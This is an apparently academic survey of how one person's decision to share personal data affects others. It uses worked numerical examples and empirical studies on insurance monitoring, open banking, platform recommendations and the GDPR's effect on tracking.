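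A user who spends an amount of time *a* on the service gets

a − a²/2 + βaā + (ρ − ω)ξa.

Here ā is average use, β is the strength of the network effect, and ρ is a user's benefit from having her data stored. The number of attacks is ω = ξā/C, where *C* is the firm's level of data protection. When average use rises by one unit, each other user gains β from the network effect and loses ξ²/C from the extra attacks for each unit of her own use. The spillover is therefore positive if the firm stores little or protects the data well, and negative otherwise.

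With β = 0.25, ρ = 0.5 and C = 1, the two effects balance when the firm stores half the data:

| Fraction of data stored | Use that each person chooses | Use that would be best for users as a group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

When a service stores a little of its users' data, the service improves and people use it more. They use it less if it stores everything, but still more than would be best for them as a group, because each user ignores the hackers that her own data attract.

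A firm can also store too much data or too little. Fainmesser and colleagues compare the firm's choice with the one that maximises a weighted sum of consumer surplus and profit. A firm that earns money only from use, for example through subscriptions, never stores or protects more data than this optimum, and may do too little of both. In their numerical examples, firms that earn much of their money from the data itself typically store too much, and often also spend too much on protecting it.

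Data protection can be excessive because it encourages firms to collect more data. Users who feel safer are more active, which makes storing their data more profitable. A legal minimum for protection can therefore harm users if it leads a firm that already stores too much data to store even more. Fainmesser and colleagues find that a slightly stricter minimum harms users of some firms that earn income from both user activity and data. It helps users of firms that depend mainly on data, because those firms already store nearly everything.

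## How sharing changes the offers made to everyone else

In most of the models so far, Ben's sharing affects Ann because his data help a firm predict her. In the privacy-choice externality, which Rhodes and Zhou study in a game between consumers and firms, his sharing instead affects her through the prices and products that firms offer.

### The decision to share

The game has three stages. Each consumer first decides whether to let firms track her. She knows her *privacy cost*, which covers every effect of sharing except those on her purchases. Fear of hackers raises this cost, while an app that works better with her data lowers it and can make it negative. Firms then make personalised offers to the people who share and a standard offer to everyone else. Finally, consumers find out what they like and decide what to buy.

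A consumer opts in to data sharing if her privacy cost is below the gain she expects from personalised offers. That gain can depend on *s*, the fraction of consumers who opt in. In equilibrium, if people expect a fraction *s* to opt in, exactly that fraction has a privacy cost below the resulting gain. There is always at least one equilibrium, and only one if the gain stays the same or shrinks as more people opt in. If the gain grows, there can be several.

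For example, let privacy costs be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A consumer who shares gets 1 − 0.2s from the market, before her privacy cost, and one who does not gets 0.6 − 0.2s. The gain from sharing is always 0.4, so 40% of consumers share. Everyone gets at least 0.6 − 0.2s, sharers get another 0.4 each, and their privacy costs add up to s²/2, so average consumer surplus is

0.6 − 0.2s + 0.4s − s²/2 = 0.6 + 0.2s − 0.5s².

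| Share who opt in | A sharer gets, before her privacy cost | A non-sharer gets | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% (consumer optimum) | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 40% (equilibrium) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.80 | – | 0.30 |

In equilibrium, consumers are no better off on average than if nobody could share. Each sharer makes the others worse off by 0.2 in total, so she should share only if her privacy cost is below 0.2, but she shares whenever it is below 0.4.

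### Why too many people share, or too few

Rhodes and Zhou prove that too many people share, by the consumer standard, whenever the equilibrium has both sharers and non-sharers and more sharing makes both groups worse off.

Slightly less sharing than occurs in equilibrium would be better. In equilibrium, some consumer is indifferent between sharing and refusing, so if she stopped sharing, she would lose nothing and everyone else would gain.

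Second, sharing above the equilibrium level would make every consumer worse off. Whatever a consumer chooses when more people share, the same choice would bring her more in equilibrium, where fewer people share. Her equilibrium choice is her best one there, so she does at least that well. The level of sharing that is best for consumers must therefore be below the equilibrium level.

By the same argument, too few people share when sharing benefits others. If the payoffs in the example were 1 + 0.2s and 0.6 + 0.2s, 40% would still share, but the optimum would be 60%.

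The proof relies on an indifferent consumer, so it can fail when everyone makes the same choice. If every privacy cost in the original example were below 0.2, everyone would share, and each person's net gain would exceed the 0.2 loss she imposes on the others. Universal sharing would then be best for consumers despite the harm. If all privacy costs were between 0.2 and 0.4, everyone would still share, but consumers would be best off if nobody did.

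Suppose firms start with everybody's data, and a new law lets consumers withhold theirs at no cost. The second step of the proof also shows that, with negative spillovers, this law benefits every consumer as long as some of them use it. In the example, sharing falls from 100% to 40%. People who keep sharing gain 0.12 each because others have stopped, and those who stop gain at least as much. With negative spillovers, however, too many people will still share under such a law.

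This does not hold in every model. Yufei Chen compares a market where a consumer can hide her purchase history with one where she cannot, using the equilibrium that is best for firms in each. The option to hide raises firms' profits and total surplus but lowers the consumer's expected surplus.

### Recommendations that weaken price competition

Whether the spillovers are negative depends on how firms use the data. Rhodes and Zhou start with a platform where several sellers offer different versions of a product, and each seller charges everyone the same price. A consumer who has not shared her data visits sellers in random order and incurs a small search cost for every visit after the first. If a seller charges too much, she may move on and never return. If she has shared her data, the platform recommends the version that suits her best, so she has little reason to look further. The recommended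 seller then loses the sale only if she prefers to buy nothing. As more people share, sellers lose fewer customers by raising their prices, and everyone pays more.

Better data security can therefore hurt consumers. In an example with two sellers, production is free, each consumer values each version between 0 and 1, and a visit costs 0.02. A recommendation is worth 0.017 to each consumer. If sharing has a privacy cost above that, nobody shares, the price is 0.445 and each consumer's surplus is 0.233. If better security eliminates the privacy cost, everyone shares to get a recommendation, the price rises to 0.577 and each consumer's surplus falls to 0.153.

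More competition can hurt consumers too. A recommendation is worth more when there are more sellers to choose from, so more people share. With privacy costs spread evenly between 0.025 and 0.055, the model gives these results:

| Sellers | Share who opt in | Price | Average consumer surplus | Surplus if nobody could share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
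| 3 | 25% | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

A third seller still helps consumers, because the wider choice matters more than the slightly higher price. A fourth and a fifth seller make consumers worse off, and with five sellers the price is well above what a single seller would charge.

All this assumes that the platform recommends the version a consumer likes best, regardless of price. If the platform instead recommends the version whose value to her most exceeds its price, a seller that raises its price loses recommendations. More sharing then lowers prices, and too few people share.

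When sharing has positive spillovers, a right to hide data can hurt everyone. Rhodes and Zhou give an example with two sellers in which sharing brings a consumer 0.059, less than her privacy cost of between 0.06 and 0.07. If hiding were free, all consumers would hide their data. The price would rise from 0.414 to 0.481, and even the consumer with the highest privacy cost would see her surplus fall from 0.206 to 0.164. Educating consumers who share because they underestimate their privacy costs can have a similar effect. It helps everyone when spillovers are negative, but when they are positive it can leave everyone worse off, including the people it educates.

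The evidence on whether consumers gain once prices adjust is also mixed. Rhodes and Zhou cite two simulations. Minaev used Expedia hotel data to simulate personalised rankings, which saved consumers search costs and found them better matches, but also raised prices, and consumers lost on average. Calvano and colleagues simulated a recommendation algorithm and found higher prices but a net gain for consumers.

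On Amazon, recommendations seem to make competition fiercer. *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search* (Lee and Musolff, 2023) estimates that a 1% higher price makes an offer about 20% less likely to be recommended, and that 34% of consumers consider only recommended offers. As a result, a 1% price increase reduces a seller's sales by about 11%, compared with 8% without recommendations.

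The order of listings affects competition too. In an example from Kaye, who also studies Expedia, listing two Elvis-themed hotels next to each other strengthens price competition between them but makes a booking less likely. Prices may also depend on how well the platform predicts what consumers like. In the model of *Competing for Recommendations*, prices first fall and then rise as these predictions improve.

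These studies vary the recommendations rather than the number of people who share their data. They provide evidence on whether recommendations change prices, as the theory requires, but they do not test whether too many people opt in.

### Discounts from a higher list price

As described earlier, a seller that offers discounts to people who share has a reason to raise its list price. Suppose a single seller has no production costs, and its customers value the product at anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It charges each sharer her full value or the list price *p*, whichever is lower. Its profit per consumer is

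(1 − s) × p(1 − p) + s × (p − p²/2).

Revenue from non-sharers is highest at a list price *p* of 0.5, while revenue from sharers keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. The seller's total revenue is highest at *p* = 1/(2 − *s*), where *s* is the fraction of consumers who share their data.

| Share who opt in | List price | Average consumer surplus | Seller's profit per consumer | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
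| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.333 | 0.389 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Sharing her data doesn't change what a consumer gains from her own purchases here. If she values the product at more than the list price, she pays the list price either way. If she values it at less, sharing gets her a discount, but the discounted price equals her full value. A slightly better app is therefore enough to persuade her to share, and if everyone does, consumers lose their whole surplus. That outcome is the worst in the table by the consumer standard but the best by the social standard, because the seller no longer prices anyone out of the market.

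With several sellers, consumers do gain from sharing their data. If a consumer who shares likes two products almost equally, the sellers compete for her with discounts. These discounts are worth more when list prices are higher, and list prices rise as more people share, so the gain from sharing rises too. There can then be several equilibria, and every consumer prefers the one with the fewest sharers. In Rhodes and Zhou's example with two sellers, 91% of consumers share, but consumer surplus would be about 9% higher at the consumer optimum of 47%. In a similar example for recommendations, 65% share, and surplus would be 3% higher at the optimum of 41%. The numbers in both examples are illustrative, but they show that a large excess of sharing can cause only a fairly small loss of consumer surplus.

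A second seller can leave consumers worse off than a monopoly would. Suppose the product costs 0.75 to make and consumers again value each version at between 0 and 1. Under monopoly, sharing brings no gain, so nobody with a positive privacy cost shares, and average consumer surplus is 0.0078. With two sellers and small enough privacy costs, everyone shares and surplus falls to 0.0052, before subtracting those costs. Each seller now knows exactly what its customers would pay, and it faces little competition for most of them because few people value both versions at more than 0.75.

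### Custom products that worsen the standard range

A firm can also use data to design a product for each customer. Rhodes and Zhou consider a monopolist that sells custom products to people who share their data and a standard range to everyone else. People who share can still buy from the standard range, so improving that range lowers the price the firm can charge for custom products. As more people share, the firm therefore makes its standard products worse and stops serving customers who care little about quality.

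In their numerical example, a customer with taste θ values quality *q* at θq, tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and quality *q* costs q³ to produce. A customer with a taste of 0.8 who shares her data gets a custom product of quality 0.52, the efficient level. The standard range changes as follows:

| Share who opt in | Non-sharers who buy nothing | Standard quality for a taste of 0.8 | Her surplus |
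|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.089 |
| One third | 60% | 0.41 | 0.054 |
| Two thirds | 75% | 0.26 | 0.009 |

A consumer's surplus is the same whether or not she shares, because the firm prices the custom product to leave her exactly as well off as a standard product would. If everyone shared, the firm would drop the standard range and take the entire surplus. Rhodes and Zhou analyse only a monopolist, since competition between firms that sell ranges of products is hard to solve. They note that strong enough competition would make the standard range efficient, and the spillover onto other consumers would disappear.

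For both discounts and custom products, the spillover arises because sharers can also take the public offer. If they could not, the firm would have no reason to make that offer worse. But barring sharers from the public offer would not help them, because a monopolist could then charge each sharer the most she would pay.

### Similar customers on either side of a price threshold

Sun combines a seller's price response with correlated data. In the main example, an online retailer knows whether a customer is a big spender. The customer will later get a quote from the insurer in the earlier example. He values the policy at either 3 or 1, and the insurer charges 3 if it thinks the chance that he values it at 3 is above one third, and 1 otherwise. Without data, the insurer puts that chance at 0.375, so it charges 3.

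Half of the retailer's customers are big spenders. The retailer promises to tell the insurer who half of them are and to put everyone else in a pool. The average chance in the pool is exactly one third, so the insurer charges everyone in the pool a price of 1. Customers who are not big spenders will pay the retailer for the prospect of a cheaper policy, which raises the retailer's revenue per customer from 1.50 to 1.75.

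What the insurer learns about this customer also changes its estimates for people like him, who may never have used the retailer. With probability 1/4 the retailer identifies him as a big spender and their estimates rise. With probability 3/4 he is in the pool and they fall. Sun's formulas give these results for three such people:

| Person | Estimate and price without disclosure | If he is identified | If he is in the pool | Change in her surplus | Change in the insurer's profit | Change in total surplus |
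|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold, loosely related to him | 0.313, pays 1 | 0.375, pays 3 | 0.292, pays 1 | −0.188 | 0.031 | −0.156 |
| Just below the threshold, closely related to him | 0.313, pays 1 | 0.438, pays 3 | 0.271, pays 1 | −0.219 | 0.078 | −0.141 |
| Just above the threshold, loosely related to him | 0.350, pays 3 | 0.413, pays 3 | 0.329, pays 1 | 0.494 | 0.009 | 0.503 |

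Here "pays" refers to the price the insurer quotes, and a customer buys only if the policy is worth that much to her. People who would have had the low price anyway can only lose, while those who would have faced the high price can only gain.

Sun concludes that disclosure does the most harm to people whom it only just carries over the threshold. That is true of total surplus, which falls when someone who values the policy at 1 goes without it. A closely related person is less likely to be in that position once the insurer has raised its estimate. By the consumer standard, however, disclosure harms the closely related person more, as the first two rows show, because she is more likely to have lost a large saving.

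The retailer ignores all of this when it decides what to disclose. Its disclosure raises the total surplus from its own customer's policy by 0.5. A more cautious rule would never make the insurer more than two thirds sure that a customer is a big spender. It would raise this surplus by only 0.33, but the loosely related person just below the threshold would keep her low price. The cautious rule is better for society if there are at least two people like her for each customer whose data the retailer discloses. Letting people like her veto the use of the customer's data in setting their own prices would also protect them.

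Competition changes who loses from disclosure. If a rival offered the same policy at 2.80, the insurer could charge at most that and would charge 1 for any estimate up to about 0.357. The person at 0.350 would then get the low price without any disclosure, so disclosure could only hurt her. If the rival charged 2.67 or less, the insurer would give the retailer's customer the low price anyway, and the retailer would gain nothing by disclosing his data.

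### When a platform mixes customers together

One consumer's sharing can affect others even when their data are unrelated and the platform acts in consumers' interests. A platform that wants low prices for its users may hide information from sellers, much as Uber hides riders' destinations from drivers. In *The Value of Data Records*, Galperti, Levkun and Perego (2022) study a platform that groups customers who value a product differently, so that the seller cannot tell them apart. Each customer in a group then affects the price the others pay. They call this effect a *pooling externality*.

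Suppose some customers value a product at 1 and others at 2. If a group has equal numbers of each, the seller earns as much by charging 1 as by charging 2 and losing half the customers, and we can assume it charges 1. The customers who value the product at 2 then save 1 each. Those who value it at 1 gain nothing from buying, but they create a positive spillover because the seller would charge 2 without them. Adding another high-value customer creates a negative spillover because 2 then becomes the more profitable price.

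*Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti, Liu and Perego, 2024) shows that these spillovers can lead to too little or too much sharing. In its model, consumers sell their data to a platform at a market price, and those who refuse cannot buy the product but keep some outside benefit. One example has 100 low-value consumers, 200 high-value consumers, and a platform that gains 0.4 for each unit of surplus its users get from buying.

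If the outside benefit is 0.5, nobody shares. The platform would pay a low-value consumer at most 0.4 for her data, which is less than the 0.5 she would give up. Without low-value consumers, the seller would charge 2, so high-value consumers have no reason to share either. If both kinds shared, each pair of one low-value and one high-value consumer would create 1.4 for themselves and the platform and give up 1, so with 100 such pairs the total gain lost is 40.

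If the outside benefit is 0.1, all 300 consumers share their data. The platform can get the low price for only 100 of the 200 high-value consumers, but all 200 share because each has a one-in-two chance of saving 1. The second hundred create no additional low prices and only reduce the first hundred's chances of getting one. The outside benefits that the second hundred give up by sharing, 10 in total, are therefore wasted.

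The market works well if the platform cares more about the seller's profit than about consumers' surplus. The platform then tells the seller everything it knows about consumers, so they aren't grouped together and one can't affect another. Consumers get no surplus from buying, but they share their data when they should because its price reflects its full value to the platform. This conclusion is based on the welfare of consumers and the platform, and excludes the seller's profit.

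Pooling also changes the effect of a right to hide data. In *Privacy and the Value of Data*, Galperti and Perego (2023) add buyers about whom the platform knows little. Suppose the platform knows that 10 buyers value the product at 1 and 20 value it at 2. It knows nothing specific about another 40, each of whom has a 75% chance of valuing it at 2. If the platform can use the data freely, it groups the 10 low-value buyers with 20 of the unknown ones. About 15 of those 20 value the product at 2 and save 1 each.

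If buyers can withhold their data, the 20 known high-value buyers can pass as unknown, so the platform has to give them the same chance of a low price as the unknown buyers. Those 20 buyers gain 5 in total, but the surplus of the unknown buyers falls from 15 to 7.5, so buyers as a whole lose 2.5.

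## What refusing to share reveals

People often know their own type when they decide whether to share their data. A driver knows how often she speeds, and a borrower knows how often he misses a bill. Like the non-smokers mentioned earlier, people with favorable data then share it, so firms take a refusal as a bad sign. Rhodes and Zhou assume instead that people decide before they know their type, in which case a firm learns nothing from a refusal.

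Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how far this can go. Suppose people can prove their type at no cost. The person with the best type shares, because the firm would otherwise treat her as average. That lowers the average among the rest, so the next-best person shares too, and so on until only the worst type is left with nothing to gain from sharing. The firm ends up knowing everyone's type, even though sharing is voluntary. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

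### An insurance pool that shrinks

Suppose five customers will cost their insurers 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 in claims. Each customer knows her own cost but insurers do not, and competition keeps premiums equal to expected costs. Without data, everyone pays 300. A customer can share data that prove her cost, but she then loses privacy that she values at 60.

The first customer would pay 160 in total by sharing and the second 260, so both share rather than pay 300. The remaining three cost insurers 400 on average, so insurers raise the price to 400 for anyone who refuses to share. The third customer would not have shared to avoid a price of 300, but she does to avoid 400. The last two customers cost 450 on average, so the price rises to 450. The fourth would pay 460 in total by sharing, so she refuses and the process stops.

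| Customer's cost | Premium before | Premium after | Privacy loss | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 60 | +140 |
| 200 | 300 | 200 | 60 | +40 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 60 | −60 |
| 400 | 300 | 450 | 0 | −150 |
| 500 | 300 | 450 | 0 | −150 |

Premiums still total 1,500, because sharing has not changed what anyone costs to insure, but the customers have lost privacy worth 180. The third customer pays the same premium as before and has given up her privacy only to avoid the higher price for refusers.

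When the first customer shares, she gains 140. The price for the other four rises from 300 to 350, which costs them 200 in total. The group therefore loses 60, which equals her privacy loss. Because insurers break even throughout, having nobody share is both the consumer optimum and the social optimum here.

If insurers were more suspicious and assumed that only the costliest customer refuses, they would charge refusers 500. The fourth customer would then prefer to share, at a total cost of 460, which would make the insurers' assumption correct. This second equilibrium is worse, with a privacy loss of 240 instead of 180.

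### What stops the unravelling

Privacy costs stop the process, but they can also make it more wasteful. If insurers start from the pooled price of 300, as before, the outcome depends on the cost of sharing as follows:

| Privacy loss per sharer | Customers who share | Price for refusers | Total privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 500 | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 450 | 180 |
| 90 | 3 | 450 | 270 |
| 140 | 2 | 400 | 280 |
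| 190 | 1 | 350 | 190 |
| 210 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

If better data security reduced the privacy loss from 210 to 140, these customers would therefore be 280 worse off in total. Only a much larger improvement would eliminate most of the waste.

The process would also stop if customers did not know their own costs. Each would then expect to pay 300 on average whether or not she shared, so nobody would give up privacy worth 60.

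Finally, firms may be unable to tell why someone refused. Suppose there are ten customers, two at each cost, and one of each pair never shares, on principle. Once the other customers with costs of 100 and 200 have shared, the price for refusers rises only to 337.50, because some low-cost customers are still among them. Nobody else wants to share at that price, so two people share instead of the six who would have if nobody had refused on principle. But the principled refuser with a cost of 100 now pays 337.50 instead of 300, although her reason for refusing has nothing to do with her risk.

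### When sharing creates value

In the insurance example, data only change who pays. Suppose instead that monitoring makes people drive more carefully and reduces each sharer's claims by 30%. If the five customers share, their premiums plus privacy losses are 130, 200, 270, 340 and 410, and all of them share. Total claims fall by 450 and total privacy losses are 300, so the group gains 150.

The fourth and fifth customers still pay more than the original 300. The first customer's sharing also remains wasteful, since it prevents only 30 in claims and she values the privacy she loses at 60. Her low claims give her the strongest private reason to share, but they also leave less for monitoring to prevent.

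Data can also create value by making a loan or sale possible, for example when a lender would otherwise turn down a creditworthy borrower or a shop's price would put off a buyer. A shopper can benefit from revealing that she will not pay much, since the seller may then offer her a discount.

Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, ask when shoppers benefit from being able to prove how much they value a product. They start with the setup from the earlier discount example, where values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the price without data is 0.5. If a customer can reveal only her exact value or nothing, sharing never makes her better off than she would be without personalised prices, because a seller that knows her exact value charges her that amount. Anyone who values the product at more than the price charged to customers who refuse to share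 will therefore refuse too, which keeps that price at 0.5 or above. In one equilibrium, nobody shares and the price stays at 0.5. In another, the seller assumes that anyone who refuses has a value of 1, so everyone shares and the seller takes the whole surplus.

Customers do better if they can reveal a range for their value instead of the exact number. Those with values above 0.5 prove only that their value is between 0.5 and 1, those with values between 0.25 and 0.5 prove only that range, and so on. The seller earns most by charging the lowest value in each range, so everyone buys. Average consumer surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.167 and profit from 0.25 to 0.333, and nobody is worse off. No customer gains by proving her exact value, because she would then pay at least as much as she does with the ranges. However, customers and sellers have to settle on these ranges, and the equilibrium in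 which the seller takes all the surplus is still possible.

When sellers compete, even an all-or-nothing choice can help customers. In another example from Ali and colleagues, customers live along a street two miles long with a shop at each end, and travelling costs them 1 per mile. Without data, each shop charges 2. In the equilibrium they construct, customers in the middle half of the street reveal their address to both shops, while the others reveal it only to the more distant shop, which offers them a price of 0, its production cost. The nearer shop correctly infers that customers who hide their address live close by, but it can charge them only 1 because of the distant shop's offer. Customers in the middle pay even less. The average price falls from 2 to 0.75, and customers' whole gain comes from the shops' profits, since everyone still buys from the nearer shop.

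This works because customers can share their data with one shop and refuse the other, which a single consent covering every shop would not allow.

### Drivers who accept monitoring

Car insurance is a good place to look for unravelling, since drivers know something about their own risk and insurers want to learn it. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of a large US insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months to record behaviour such as speed, harsh braking and driving at night. Those who agreed got an immediate discount averaging 4.6%, and a later discount or surcharge that depended on how they drove.

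Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, and used the change among unmonitored drivers as a control. Drivers who opted in had about 30% fewer claims while the device was in the car. This drop explained 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to opt in, as the theory predicts. But some riskier drivers also opted in. In the six months after monitoring, the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more claims than unmonitored drivers, while the best-scoring fifth had 60% fewer.

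The pool did not unravel, since only about 15% of eligible new customers in the states used for the main estimates completed the monitoring programme. In the model, participation this low implies that the average driver requires an expected gain of $93, or about 12% of her annual premium, before accepting monitoring. That amount reflects hassle, the effort of careful driving and any mistaken beliefs about the programme, as well as the value of privacy.

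The insurer also did not raise prices for people who refused. According to the model, it would have gained little by doing so, because those customers could have moved to a rival. Its most profitable policy would have been a surcharge of only 2.7% for people who refused and an initial discount of 22.1% for people who agreed.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme raised total surplus by $13.30 per driver per year. Consumers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while its rivals lost $6.20. Safer driving accounted for 64% of the total gain, so the programme resembles the version of the insurance example in which monitoring reduces claims.

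But this calculation holds the prices for unmonitored drivers fixed, both at the insurer and at its rivals, so it cannot show whether refusers would pay more in the long run. Rivals lost money partly because safe drivers left, and might eventually raise their prices to compensate. Monitored drivers were also a small part of the market at the time, an estimated 4% or less in 2014. By 2017, insurers with more than 60% of the market offered monitoring, so refusing may have become more informative since then.

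### Borrowers who share their bank records

Open banking lets customers pass their bank records to other lenders, which its supporters expect to increase competition. He, Huang and Zhou (2023) show in *Open banking* that it can leave all borrowers worse off, even though sharing is voluntary.

In their model, a bank competes with a fintech, a lender that relies on advanced software to assess borrowers. Good borrowers repay their loans and bad ones never do. Each lender tests every applicant. Good borrowers always pass, but so do some bad ones. A lender that wins a customer therefore has to worry that its rival made no offer because the customer failed the rival's test. This problem, called the *winner's curse*, is worse for the lender with the less accurate test, which sometimes makes no offer even to applicants who pass. The other lender then faces less competition and charges more.

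Suppose 90% of borrowers are good and the highest possible interest rate is 36%. The bank detects 40% of bad borrowers. The fintech detects 35% without bank records and 80% with them. A few borrowers, good and bad alike, never share because they value their privacy. The formulas of He and colleagues then give these results:

| | Average rate for good borrowers who share | Average rate for good borrowers who refuse | Chance that a bad borrower gets a loan |
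|---|---|---|---|
| No open banking | – | 9.8% | 84% |
| Everyone has to share | 11.2% | – | 61% |
| Voluntary, 2% never share | 10.4% | 36.0% | 61% |
| Voluntary, 5% never share | 9.1% | 35.9% | 62% |

If 2% of borrowers never share, every borrower is worse off than before. All the other good borrowers share, and so do about 92% of the other bad ones. Those who share face a fintech that has less competition because it has a large advantage over the bank. About 35% of those who refuse are bad borrowers, compared with 10% of the population, so a good borrower who refuses for privacy reasons pays almost the maximum rate.

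If 5% of borrowers never share, refusal is a slightly weaker sign of a bad borrower. More bad borrowers refuse, which improves the group that shares, and good borrowers in that group now pay less than before open banking. Those who refuse still do badly. If nobody cared about privacy, only bad borrowers would have a reason to refuse, so everyone would share and the outcome would be the same as if sharing were compulsory.

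Total surplus can rise even when every borrower is worse off. If a loan to a bad borrower costs the lender more than it benefits the borrower, lenders gain more from making fewer such loans than borrowers lose.

The harm to all borrowers also depends on the fintech becoming much better than the bank at screening them. If bank records raised the fintech's detection rate only to 45% and everyone shared, good borrowers would pay 9.4%, less than before. Competition between several equally capable fintechs would also prevent the harm. But Dosis and Lashkar (2025) give a similar warning in *The Welfare Effects of Open Banking*. In their model, the bank uses collateral to tell borrowers apart, and giving a competing fintech free access to borrowers' information does not necessarily raise welfare.

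Nam, in *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, examined 2.3 million applications to a German fintech between 2018 and 2022, in which applicants could choose whether to share their bank transactions. Those with the lowest credit scores were about 30% more likely to share than those with the highest. This can still fit the idea that people with good news share first, because credit scores are less accurate for people with low scores, who therefore have more to gain by correcting them. Among borrowers who looked alike without the bank data, those who shared it defaulted less.

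Sharing raised the chance of approval by up to 11.7 percentage points and lowered interest rates by up to 2.2 points, depending on the applicant's credit score. These figures come from comparing similar applicants who did and did not share, so unobserved differences could explain part of the gain. But Nam found similar results for people who first applied without sharing their data and later applied again and shared it. The lender also showed little sign of using the data to charge people more than their risk justified.

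Small firms can also benefit from sharing their data. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) studies a British scheme that since 2017 has required large banks to share a firm's records with other lenders if the firm asks. Only firms with annual sales of up to £25 million qualify. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Who Benefits When Banks Must Share Your Data*, these firms became 25% more likely than larger ones to start borrowing from a non-bank lender, and they received better terms. But the benefits went mainly to firms that already had good access to credit.

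*The Distributional Effects of Data Interoperability* (Nguyen, 2025) found that US mortgage lenders who joined a data-sharing network received more applications and had fewer defaults than other lenders. Easier applications and better screening could both explain this. But if safe borrowers simply moved to lenders in the network, the other lenders would be left with a riskier pool, like the insurers' remaining customers in the earlier example.

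Nam comes closest to testing whether sharing harms those who refuse. As the Philadelphia Fed explains, she grouped applicants by characteristics such as credit score, age, gender and income. In groups where more people shared, those who refused were less likely to get a loan, but the effect was moderate. Nam suggests the lender knows some people refuse for reasons like privacy, as in the example with principled refusers. The groups may differ in other ways that affect approval, so this comparison is weaker evidence than her results for people who applied both with and without their data.

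## Spillovers measured in real markets

To put a money value on how Ben's opt-in affects Ann, a researcher needs to measure three things: how much his data improve a firm's predictions about her, how the firm then changes what it offers her, and how much she gains or loses from that change. The first is unnecessary if his sharing affects her only through a shop's list price. The studies of social networks and DNA databases made only the first measurement, and the car insurance study held prices for unmonitored drivers fixed.

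### A travel company before and after the GDPR

In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) used records from an anonymous company that works for many of the largest online travel agencies. When someone searches for a flight or hotel on an agency's site, the company predicts whether she will buy there. If a purchase looks unlikely, it shows her advertisements from rival agencies and airlines, which pay for each click. It recognises returning visitors by their cookies, small files it stores in their browsers.

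From 25 May 2018, the GDPR required sites to ask before sharing data with a company like this. Anyone who refuses disappears from its records and sees none of its advertisements. Aridor and colleagues could not observe refusals, so they inferred them from the fall in the number of cookies. They used data from mid-April to 20 July 2018 to compare travel sites for Italy, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain with sites for the United States, Canada and Russia, where the law did not apply. They estimated the law's effect as the change on the European sites minus the change on the others.

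| Outcome | Estimated effect of the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Cookies observed | −12.5% |
| Searches recorded | −10.7% |
| Share of cookies that return four weeks later | +8% (from 6.0% to 6.5%) |
| Clicks on advertisements | −13.5% |
| Advertisers' average bid per click | +12% |
| Advertising revenue | −17%, not statistically significant |

The comparison is valid only if the two groups of sites would have followed the same trend without the law. They followed the same trend before it took effect, and adjusting for seasonal travel made the estimates slightly larger.

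The 12.5% only approximates the share of people who refused. Some sites complied late or not at all, so the refusal rate on sites that did ask was probably higher. But someone who deletes her cookies after every visit counts as a new person each time, so one refusal can remove several cookies.

The share of cookies that returned seems to have risen because cookies that seldom returned had disappeared. Of every 1,000 cookies before the law, about 60 returned four weeks later. After the law, there were about 875, of which about 57 returned. The 125 missing cookies therefore account for only about three returns, less than half the usual rate. This suggests that the people who still shared their data behaved much as before, so the company could not necessarily follow any one of them for longer.

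### How refusing removes noise

Before the GDPR, people who wanted privacy could delete their cookies, browse in private mode or use software that gave them a new identifier for every search. The company still received their searches, but each seemed to come from a new person who never returned. It could not tell these searches from those of people who really had searched only once. If Ann kept her cookies and had just made her first search, the company might therefore underestimate the chance that she would come back and buy.

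The law gave privacy-conscious people a simpler and more effective option. When they refused consent, the company no longer received their searches, so its data no longer included returning users mistaken for new ones.

Aridor and colleagues give an example of how this affects advertisers. Five people click on an ad and three of them buy something, but one of the buyers blocks cookies. The advertiser cannot connect her purchase to her click, so it counts two sales from five clicks, or 40%. If she refuses consent instead, she never sees the ad, and the advertiser counts two sales from four clicks, or 50%. If a sale is worth 100 to the advertiser, a click now seems worth 50 instead of 40, although the other four people behaved the same.

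Several findings support this explanation. The share of cookies with only one search fell by about 12.8% on one large site that had introduced a consent request. A statistical model of search histories had to include a group of cookie deleters to fit the data from before the law, but not to fit the data from after it. The share of returning cookies rose on every browser except Internet Explorer, whose users were probably less likely to know how to avoid tracking.

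Aridor and colleagues also consider *selective consent*, in which people agree on sites they use often and refuse on others. They find some evidence of it, but it cannot easily explain the higher bids, because it would leave the company with customers who are loyal to the site they are visiting, and these are worth less to rival agencies. Bids also rose gradually, whereas a shortage of people to advertise to should have raised them at once. Nor can the rise be explained by more advertisers entering the auctions, since their number did not increase. They still caution that their evidence on the mechanism is not conclusive.

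Here Ben's refusal helps the firm predict Ann, who shares her data, whereas in the correlation models his sharing helps a firm predict her even if she refuses. But the study compares refusing with hiding, not with sharing. If Ben had stopped deleting his cookies and consented, his false identities would also have disappeared, and the firm would have gained his data. We therefore can't tell from the study whether predictions about Ann get better or worse when one more person opts in.

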